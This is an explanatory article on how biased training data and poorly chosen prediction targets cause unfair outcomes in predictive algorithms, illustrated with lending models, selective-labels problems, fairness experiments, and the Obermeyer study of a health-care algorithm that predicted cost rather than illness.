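# Biased training data and flawed definitions of success in predictive algorithms

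## The parts of a predictive algorithm

A predictive algorithm is a procedure that estimates something unknown about a person from records of what happened to other people. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and social-media companies to order the posts each user sees. Most now come from machine learning, in which a computer program derives a rule from many examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. People still choose the examples and what the rule should predict. Those choices are easiest to see in a simple case, such as a lender's model for deciding on loan applications.

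### How a lender builds a model

The lender wants to make good loans, but a computer cannot predict which loans will be "good" until someone defines the word as a quantity that can be recorded. This quantity is the target. The lender might choose whether a borrower falls 90 days behind on payments within two years, whether that happens within one year, or how much profit each customer brings in. Each choice could rank the same applicants differently. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes "creditworthiness" as a construct that arose out of the business of extending credit, not as a property that people either have or lack. Facts about borrowers therefore cannot determine which target is correct.

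The target may depend heavily on what data a company has. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report on six months of fieldwork in the data science team of a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked. A subsidiary that they call CarCorp collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. A manager wanted better leads, and the staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom the particular dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the staff turned to credit scores, which they had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. According to market analysis and trade lore, a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became to predict whether a person's score was above that threshold. Many people scored between 476 and 525, where the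 models did slightly better than a coin flip at best, and the company halted the project.

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. At CarCorp, the score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for the person's chance of getting finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. By the end, an analyst was blaming the failure on the difficulty of telling low scores apart, and no longer on the difficulty of defining a good lead. This example comes from one project, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in several others at the same firm.

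After choosing a target, the lender gathers past cases into a table with one row for each borrower. Most of the columns hold features, written X, which are facts the lender knew when it made the decision, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. One column holds the label, written Ỹ (read "Y-tilde"), which is the recorded value of the target. It is 1 if the borrower fell behind and 0 if not. People decide which borrowers and which facts to include.

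Next comes the fitting. The lender runs a program that looks for a scoring rule r, which turns an applicant's features into a number between 0 and 1. A common method is to pick the rule with the smallest average squared error over the n past cases:

average error = (1/n) × Σ (r(xᵢ) − ỹᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and ỹᵢ are the features and the label of borrower i. Suppose that 100 past borrowers have identical features and that 12 of them have the label 1, meaning that their files show a missed payment. If the rule gives them all the score s, their average error is 0.12(1 − s)² + 0.88s², which is smallest at s = 0.12. The best score is therefore the share of similar past borrowers whose files show a missed payment. Real files contain too many combinations of features to count this share directly, so the program assumes a general form for the rule, such as a weighted sum of the features, and searches for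 the weights that make the error smallest. The error is calculated from the recorded labels, not from what the borrowers really did, so if the files had shown 20 missed payments among the hundred, through clerical error or for any other reason, the best score would have been 0.20.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls the program that fits the model the "trainer" and the resulting scoring rule the "screener". The paper stresses that once people have chosen the data, the target, the available features and the fitting procedure, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. For example, if left-handed police officers performed as well as right-handed ones in past records, a model for hiring police would give handedness no weight, whatever its programmers believed.

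Before using the rule, the lender tests it on past cases held back from the fitting. This guards against a rule that fits the quirks of one set of files and fails on new applicants, but not against wrong labels. As Passi and Barocas point out, the test cases usually got their labels the same way as the training cases, so a mistake common to both cannot show up in the accuracy figures.

To turn a score into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off, and the right one depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If p is the chance that an applicant will fall behind, the expected gain from lending is (1 − p) − 6p, or 1 − 7p, which is positive only when p is below one in seven, about 14%. The applicant with a score of 0.12 therefore gets the loan, and an applicant with 0.20 does not. If a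 bad loan cost only as much as a good one earned, the cut-off would rise to one half and both would get it. The theory behind this calculation also assumes that the decision cannot change the outcome, which is often false. A college that predicts a student will drop out may step in and prevent it, and a lender that charges a risky borrower more interest may make default more likely.

### The record, the target and the outcome

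The lender's files contain only features and labels. Two other quantities matter for judging the model, and either may be missing from the files.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| X | Features | Income, debts, years in the job |
| Ỹ | Recorded label | What the file shows about missed payments |
| Y | The target, accurately measured | Whether the borrower really fell 90 days behind |
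| Y* | The outcome of interest, which the decision ought to serve | Whether the loan was a good one |

Because the fitting uses only X and Ỹ, the score approximates P(Ỹ = 1 \| X), the probability of a bad record given the features. The lender hopes that this is close to the probability of a bad loan. Ỹ differs from Y when a borrower paid on time but a processor posted the payment to the wrong account. If a borrower meets every instalment by skipping meals, the loan is a success under Y but might not be under Y*, because an honest observer might not call it one.

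In an example from Barocas and colleagues, courts know exactly which defendants failed to appear for trial, so Ỹ equals Y. But some of those defendants were avoiding prosecution, and others could not get the day off work. A model that predicts non-appearance treats both groups the same, though a judge may have good reason to treat them differently.

### What "bias" means

Writers on algorithms use the word "bias" in at least three ways, and arguments go astray when one slides into another.

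In statistics, bias is systematic error, as when a scale always reads two kilograms too heavy. If a lender's files overstated every borrower's missed payments by the same proportion, they would be biased in this sense without favouring any group over another.

In law and public debate, "bias" more often refers to the unequal treatment of groups. Gillis (2022), in *Input Fallacy*, uses it for unfairness to a vulnerable population or a legally protected group, whose sources include unrepresentative data and imperfect measurement of the outcome of interest. Unequal results can also come from accurate data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the poverty rate in the United States was twice as high for black people as for white people, and that the average black household had about a seventh of the wealth of the average white household. Given differences like these, a model with no statistical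 error will often give the groups different average scores. The differences may themselves result from discrimination, even when the data record them accurately.

It takes a separate argument to show that a difference between groups is morally wrong. Barocas and colleagues review several accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, including that it relies on irrelevant traits, expresses prejudice, or demeans people. They also stress how widely a disadvantage applies. One employer who rejects left-handed applicants is being arbitrary. If employers, schools and landlords all rejected left-handed people, handedness would begin to determine people's place in society, and the objection would be far more serious.

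A predictive algorithm can cause harm without treating one group worse than another. In *Alien Algorithms*, the mathematician and data scientist Cathy O'Neil (2016) describes software that schedules retail shifts from current weather forecasts. It saves large stores money but wrecks their workers' childcare plans. Her *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* discusses the system that the Australian government introduced to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system assumed that every recipient earned a steady income through the year, but many people's earnings varied from month to month. The number of letters to recipients rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a month. O'Neil judged that the government had optimised the system for cost savings and paid little attention to how its errors affected people.

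### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between faulty data and a faulty objective owes much to the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Their paper *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), which the *California Law Review* published in 2016, examined how US employment law would deal with unintended discrimination. The abstract focuses on how data can lead an algorithm to inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or reflect biases that are widespread in society. The full paper goes through the steps of building a model and covers the choice of target before the data.

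*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), written for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, lists four places where discrimination can enter a predictive algorithm. The first is defining the problem. An employer has to say what a "good" employee is, reasonable people will disagree, and some definitions will exclude more members of a protected group than others. The second is learning by example, where past assessments may carry prejudice or the examples may be a skewed sample. The third is granularity, where there is too little detail to judge some people accurately, as when an employer looks at a college's reputation instead of an applicant's skills. The fourth is proxies, which are features that are relevant to the job but also closely tied to group membership. (This is a different use of the word from a proxy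 for an outcome, as at CarCorp.) The testimony also discusses deliberate discrimination through a model, which Barocas and Selbst thought was a lesser worry because unintended discrimination would be far more common.

Soon after the paper appeared, O'Neil recommended it in the mathbabe post *Big Data’s Disparate Impact* (2014). O'Neil later condensed the distinction in the essay on accountability, defining an algorithm as "a system trained on historical data and optimized to some definition of success". Cooking for a family fits this definition. The data are the time available and the ingredients in the kitchen, except for instant noodles, which O'Neil excludes. Dinner succeeds if the children eat their vegetables. The children would define success differently, and over the months their definition would lead to very different meals.

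The same essay applies the two halves of the definition to a harder case, a group in California that wanted a model to help decide which reports of child abuse warrant a visit from a caseworker. One problem is that agencies have far more data on families who are poor, or who have been homeless or on welfare, than on others. The other is deciding what to optimise. A needless investigation can end with a child taken from a blameless family, and a missed case can leave a child with an abuser. Even with better data, somebody would have to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable to prevent one missed case.

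O'Neil concludes from cases like this that no algorithm is morally neutral. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that a checkers program hides no moral dilemma, and that a program's moral weight comes from how people use it. This is a fair objection to her conclusion, but it doesn't refute the definition of an algorithm, because a checkers program also has a definition of success, even though nobody disputes it.

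Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar division, drawing on economics and law. They name three places where discrimination can enter: the choice of outcome to predict, the choice of features to make available, and the training procedure, which includes the choice of past cases. They illustrate the first with a police force that uses a model to hire officers. If the model is built to predict arrests, it will favour applicants who resemble officers with many arrests and pass over those who would be good at winning a neighbourhood's trust. They also argue mathematically that any discrimination in the finished rule can be fully divided into contributions from these three choices.

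This makes them more hopeful than O'Neil. The builder of a model has to write down what "good workers" means, which a hiring manager may be unable to do, and a court can ask whether that was a reasonable thing to want. Their hope depends on firms keeping their data and design choices for inspection. It also doesn't extend to systems such as web search and online advertising, where companies refit the model constantly and may not store a fixed version to examine.

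All these authors separate the choice of target from flaws in the data, and later work does the same. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in a critique of predictive decision-making, discuss the mismatch between a target and what people care about under one heading and the mismatch between training data and real use under another. But they do not all draw the line in the same place. One example is an employer that trains a model on its own past hiring decisions. Barocas and Selbst discuss this case under learning by example. Kleinberg and colleagues put it under the choice of outcome, because the builder chose to predict a human judgement, but in the same passage they also call it a form of biased data.

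Training data are biased when the records systematically misrepresent the chosen target or the people the algorithm makes predictions about. A definition of success is flawed when the chosen target, time horizon or weighting of several targets would serve the outcome of interest badly even if every record were accurate.

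## Biased training data

A lender's scores can be wrong about people even when nobody objects to the target it has chosen, such as whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within two years. The lender wants P(Y = 1 \| X), the probability of that outcome given an applicant's characteristics, for everyone who applies. Its model instead estimates P(Ỹ = 1 \| X), where Ỹ is the recorded outcome, for the people in its files. The data are biased when something systematic makes these two probabilities differ, or makes the files a much poorer guide to some groups than to others.

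Training data can be biased in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of bias may not help with another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical engineers. The first has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women until both sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves. The second has trained a model on human ratings of past job candidates, and it rates few women as suitable. He also adds data on many more women, but the model's results don't change because the new ratings are biased in the same way.

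### Too few cases

The smile detector's training data included too few women. Estimates from fewer examples are typically less accurate. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in both group A and group B, and the lender has 10,000 files on group A but only 100 on group B. The typical error in a share p estimated from n files is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.3 percentage points for A and 3 points for B. The lender could easily conclude that B's default rate is 7% or 13%.

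This error is as likely to favour group B as to harm it. A consistent disadvantage appears when the groups follow different patterns, because a program that minimises the average error over all files reduces that error most by fitting the majority. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) point out in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that this can happen even when the data cover the whole population, since a minority still supplies fewer examples. Often the sample is skewed as well. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America or Western Europe.

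Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, show how much of a gap between groups more data can close. They split each group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that comes from chance in which cases ended up in the training data. Bias here means the error that comes from a rule whose general form is too rigid to fit the group. Noise is the error that would remain even with unlimited data and the best possible rule, because the features do not fully determine the outcome. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise.

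Collecting more cases reduces the variance. Chen and colleagues tried this with census records of 32,561 people, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured how often the model placed high earners below that amount. The difference between women and men in this error rate fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. They estimated from the shape of this decline that a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain however many people they added.

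### Features that carry less information about a group

Chen and colleagues prove that when the noise differs between groups, equalising the errors requires either new information or a loss of accuracy for at least one group. Their census model missed 41% of the high earners among female managers and executives, compared with 16% among the men. They suggest that the recorded features explain more of the variation in salary among male managers than among female managers. If so, adding more managers to the data would help little, but recording more detailed job categories might.

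A feature can also be missing for one group without anybody noticing. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies US government records, which show medical care for people on public insurance but often not for people with private insurance. If two people each saw a doctor ten times last year, the records may show 10 visits for the one on public insurance and 0 for the one with private insurance, the same as for a person who never needed a doctor.

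In the paper's model, the recorded feature equals the true one with a probability that differs between groups, and is otherwise zero. During fitting, the false zeros weaken the apparent link between doctor's visits and risk, so the feature gets too small a weight. When the predictive model later scores new people, false zeros also make the privately insured look safer than they are. If high scores lead to investigations, as in fraud detection or child protection, investigators will tend to visit people who rely on public services. The paper cites Virginia Eubanks's criticism that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model for screening reports of child maltreatment, unfairly targets low-income families in this way.

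Akpinar and colleagues found that such gaps in the records can narrow differences between groups in theory but usually widened them in real data. Repairing only the weights could make matters worse, because the data used to score people still contained the false zeros. In lending, some borrowers' thin credit files pose a similar problem.

A feature may also be complete and still mean different things for different people. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years. This measure understates the stability of women who took maternity leave.

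### Labels recorded wrongly

Errors in the label do the most harm when they affect one group more than another. Suresh and Guttag note that if a factory watches some workers more closely, it will record more of their mistakes, which may seem to justify watching them more closely still. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) warns that measures of past loan repayment may understate how much members of immigrant communities have paid back, because these communities have historically made more use of informal loans.

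Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers and that 10% of each group defaults. The lender's records are correct for A, but for B they list 5% of the repaid loans as defaults.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who really defaulted | 100 | 100 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 900 | 900 |
| Repaid loans recorded as defaults | 0 | 45 |
| Defaults on file | 100 | 145 |
| Default rate the model learns | 10% | 14.5% |

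If the features reveal a person's group but nothing else about risk, the model gives everyone in A a score of 0.10 and everyone in B a score of 0.145. The lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one has a cut-off of one in seven, or about 14.3%, so it will lend to everyone in A and refuse everyone in B. Refusing B reduces its profit, because a loan to a member of B would really have earned, on average, 1 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.3 times the profit on a good loan.

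Correcting the 45 records lowers B's recorded default rate to 10% and removes the gap, without changing the target, the fitting procedure or the cut-off. Collecting more files of the same kind would not help, because 100,000 borrowers from B would produce 14,500 recorded defaults. The usual test on held-back cases would not reveal the errors either, because B's recorded rate is also 14.5% in those files.

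Deleting the column that records each borrower's group helps only if no other feature reveals the group. Without such a feature, the model scores everyone at 12.25%, the average of the two rates, and both groups get loans. But if postcodes reveal who belongs to B, the original gap returns.

The lender cannot discover the problem from its files alone, because a group with a true default rate of 14.5% and perfect records would produce the same numbers. The same problem arises in the more general method of Adriaensen and colleagues, which lets a developer specify how labels go wrong for each group and correct for it during training. When a program has to learn both the error rates and the prediction rule from the faulty records, there is no unique best answer, so the error rates have to come from knowledge of the subject or from a small sample whose true labels have been established.

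### Selective labels

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Selective labels are labels that exist only for people who received a certain decision. Courts have the same problem with bail, since a judge cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released.

A lender's files show how often *approved* applicants with certain features default, which may be very different from the rate among everyone with those features. Suppose that 100 people without steady jobs apply and 30 of them would default. A loan officer meets them all and approves the 20 who seem most reliable, of whom 2 default. The files don't record the officer's impressions, so a model trained on them will estimate that 10% of people without steady jobs default. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model and approves all 100, 30 will default.

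The error can also disadvantage applicants. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses what happens when good cases from one group are missing from the records. Suppose 60 of 100 similar applicants would repay and 40 would not, but the records include only a third of those who would repay. The records then contain 20 good payers and 40 bad ones. A rule that predicts the more common outcome would accept all 100 applicants if it were based on complete records, but it rejects them all when based on these.

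Biased data can distort testing as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants. Lenders often respond with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. One standard correction gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but it can't work for a kind of applicant the lender has always rejected, because there are no similar approved applicants to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail when past decisions determine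 whose outcomes are known, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

The model's decisions may determine which labels the lender sees next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where people also respond to the model, so that each new version changes both who applies and whose outcomes become known. It calls training only on accepted cases a "naive solution".

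Earlier decisions can change the outcomes in a model's training data. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records rarely showed them needing further care.

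### Accurate records of an unjust past

Employers long kept the members of a hypothetical group C out of steady, well-paid work. They have little to fall back on when something goes wrong, and 14.5% of them actually default. The model gives C the same score as B, but the lender's records for C are accurate, so there is nothing in them to correct.

Many writers would still call these data biased. Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for harm that arises even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled. In their example, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that matched this figure could still reinforce a stereotype, and Google changed its results to show more women. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) observes that complaints about algorithms that "reproduce bias" can cover algorithms that accurately reproduce existing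 inequalities.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* distinguishes statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, in which the data accurately record objectionable social arrangements. The paper concludes that even a perfect measure of crime would be free only of statistical bias, because crime rates depend partly on how a society defines crime.

Judging data to be societally biased requires a view of how the world ought to be. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), historical bias exists when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive trait although "in principle it should not", so identifying it requires a prior assumption about the groups. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) adds that some differences between groups may be just, and that a philosophical theory is needed to determine which.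 People who agree on all the facts about a group can therefore still disagree about whether its data are biased.

The narrow usage is better for working out what to do, though there is good reason for the broad one. A lender who hears that its data are "unbiased" may think it has nothing left to worry about, and a member of C who would have repaid loses a loan just as a member of B does. But to "correct" C's files, the lender would have to record that people repaid when they did not, and it would then lend to some people who cannot afford the debt. If refusing C is wrong, the fault lies in the lender's objective or in the labour market that left C poor. Under the definitions used so far, accurate records of injustice are therefore not biased training data, though they may be a strong reason to question the objective.

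### Which data faults do most damage

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested some of these faults separately. They used seven data sets, one of them twice with different groups, and altered only the training data. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's cases. In others they kept the cases but changed the same proportions of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They tested each model on unaltered cases and repeated every run ten times.

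Ceccon and colleagues' main measure is the share of people with a favourable true label, such as good credit risks, whom the model identifies. The table gives this share for the advantaged group minus the share for the disadvantaged group, so 0 means no gap. The last column shows how well the other features predict a person's group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They call features tied to group membership "proxies".

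| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Undamaged data | Group left out | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Group revealed by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, unmarried or divorced people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
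| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Leaving the group out entirely widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight settings, while changing all the favourable labels did so in six. For women's incomes, changing a fifth of the labels was as harmful as removing every woman from the training data. The two settings where wrong labels had no significant effect were also the two where the features were least predictive of a person's group. This fits the lending example, in which the model could penalise group B only if something in the files indicated who belonged to it.

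Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave a group out than to include it. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight settings, but in most of them the difference was well within the variation between runs, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

The small effect of underrepresentation seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues found using the same census data on income. But Chen and colleagues started with a small training set and enlarged all of it, whereas Ceccon and colleagues removed people from a large one. Even after they removed 80% of the women, well over a thousand remained. Leaving a group out should also do little harm when its members follow the same pattern as everyone else, and a great deal when they do not. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect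 inclusion.

These results support the view that bias is a data problem, but not the common assumption that the main problem is too little data on some groups. The experiment kept each target fixed and compared one data fault with another, so it cannot show that faulty data do more harm than faulty objectives. The "undamaged" data were the original data, which may also contain errors, and Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell such errors from real differences between groups. They also recommend considering several possible targets and choosing carefully among them, which goes beyond repairing records.

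### Biased data or biased programmers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment that compared two possible sources of bias, faulty data and the people who write the code. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and the others were freelancers. Each engineer built a model and applied it to 20,000 people from an international survey of adult skills, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew everyone's real test score.

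Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received data with a realistic selection problem, which the trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes as a "dataset of convenience" biased against women. Of these three, one got no help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short guide to correcting for skewed samples. Cowgill and colleagues describe the trial as preregistered, although the registry shows that it started on 3 May 2019 and was first registered on 20 May.

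The biased predictions came mostly from the biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from extra effort, because engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those given the guide did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

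Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But only about 5% of the engineers were black or Latino, so the trial provided little evidence about those groups. Two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging men's and women's models improved accuracy.

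The trial is good evidence that, for a fixed task, the quality of the sample matters more than who writes the code. It is much weaker evidence that bias in general is mainly a data problem, because the researchers chose the target themselves, a test score they could measure accurately for everyone. In a company, the programmers and their managers would first have to decide whether a mathematics score was the right thing to predict.

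## A flawed definition of success

An employer that chose sales staff by their predicted mathematics scores could hire the wrong people even if every prediction were correct, because mathematics scores don't measure how well someone sells.

A definition of success is flawed when an algorithm predicts its target well but pursuing that target does harm. In the lender's notation, Ỹ matches Y and the score estimates Y as well as the features allow, but choosing people by their scores leads to poor results on Y*, the outcome of interest.

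### How an accurate target can do harm

A target may mean different things for different groups. Suppose a clinic offers a nurse's help to every patient whose care it expects to cost at least $12,000 next year. Patients in group A receive $2,000 of care for each chronic illness they have. Those in group B receive only $1,500 because they find it harder to get to a doctor. A patient in group A qualifies with six illnesses, while one in group B needs eight, even if every prediction is accurate.

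Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define this problem formally. Let m be the best possible prediction of the target from a person's features and group, G. The target is a biased proxy for Y* if, for two groups a and b,

E[Y* \| m, G = a] ≠ E[Y* \| m, G = b]

where E stands for an average. At the clinic, people with the same predicted cost would have different average amounts of illness, depending on their group. Since m is already the best possible prediction, a better model of cost would not close the gap.

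A target can also cover too short a period. One patient might need a $20,000 operation next year and little care afterwards, while another might cost $3,000 next year but $40,000 a year once her kidneys fail in five years. A model that predicts next year's costs would rank the first patient higher, even though the second would cost more over ten years. A lender faces a similar problem when it decides how long to follow its borrowers.

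Other targets leave out important outcomes. The Framingham Risk Score, an early calculator for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering statins, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure. Coots, Linn and colleagues report in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024) that it predicted coronary disease reasonably well for black patients. But black patients had higher rates of heart failure than other groups, so a score for coronary disease alone could understate their overall risk. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure.

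Finally, an objective can ignore costs that fall on other people. An owner could in principle pursue

gain to the owner − λ × cost to others

where λ is the weight given to everyone else. Many systems in effect set λ to zero. The shift-scheduling software that O'Neil describes did so with workers' childcare, and critics of social-media feeds make a similar complaint about ranking posts by clicks and replies.

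### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known study of a flawed target comes from American health care. Many health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use algorithms to choose the patients, assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study does not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* says Optum, a health services company, sells it.

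The researchers had data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, all insured. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

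The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Care for black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the score was a misleading guide to illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

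Both results can hold because, among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport or take time off work, that some doctors may treat black patients differently, and that black patients may trust the health system less. In one trial they cite, black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a black doctor.

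Comparing average scores would not have exposed the problem, because Black patients in the sample scored slightly higher than white patients, at the 52nd percentile on average against the 50th. They also had higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2.

In the study's abstract, Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the bias to the algorithm's objective: "The bias arises because the algorithm predicts health care costs rather than illness". Later in the paper, they recommend changing "the data we feed the algorithm", by which they mean giving it a different label. They describe costs as well measured, and the cost records did not need correcting.

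The researchers estimated the effect on who got help by running a simulation. They replaced white patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the size of the gap but does not forecast what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses that were known only afterwards.

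In a more realistic test, researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different target for each. For the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, the table shows what share of each outcome they accounted for and what share of them were black. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
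|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients. The change barely affected how well the model found people with avoidable costs, so a health system mainly trying to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost almost nothing. Because only the target changed, the increase in black patients is strong evidence that the original target caused much of the disparity.

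Doctors corrected very little of the algorithm's racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the patients, features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. (An account from Chicago Booth gives 86%, which doesn't match the published counts.) These figures concern which patients the algorithm would rank highly, and the study did not test whether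 the change improved anyone's health.

### Why accuracy is a misleading check

The usual test on held-back cases measures a model against the same target used in training, so a model that predicts cost can score very well even if it identifies illness badly. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used health-risk algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that testing this way makes a mismeasured proxy harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias.

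Making predictions more accurate for each group can make the outcome less fair. Suppose the clinic's model uses the number of illnesses each patient has but not the patient's group. If the groups are equally large and equally ill, the model will predict a cost of $1,750 per illness, and patients in both groups will qualify with seven illnesses. The model overestimates B's costs and underestimates A's. Adding group membership to the features would correct these errors but bring back the thresholds of six and eight. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers fit a separate model for each group to a biased proxy.

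Leaving race out did not solve the problem at the hospital. The algorithm's features included past spending, which may already have reflected a patient's access to care.

To find the fault, someone has to compare the scores with a measure closer to the outcome of interest, and that measure may have its own problems. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. When the researchers also counted cases that only a blood test had revealed, they found the model underestimated risk for every group, most of all for black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Obermeyer and colleagues' count of chronic conditions also depended on diagnoses. If doctors missed more illness among black patients, the true gap was larger than the count showed, though the hospital's laboratory results provided a partial check.

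### Later research on health scores

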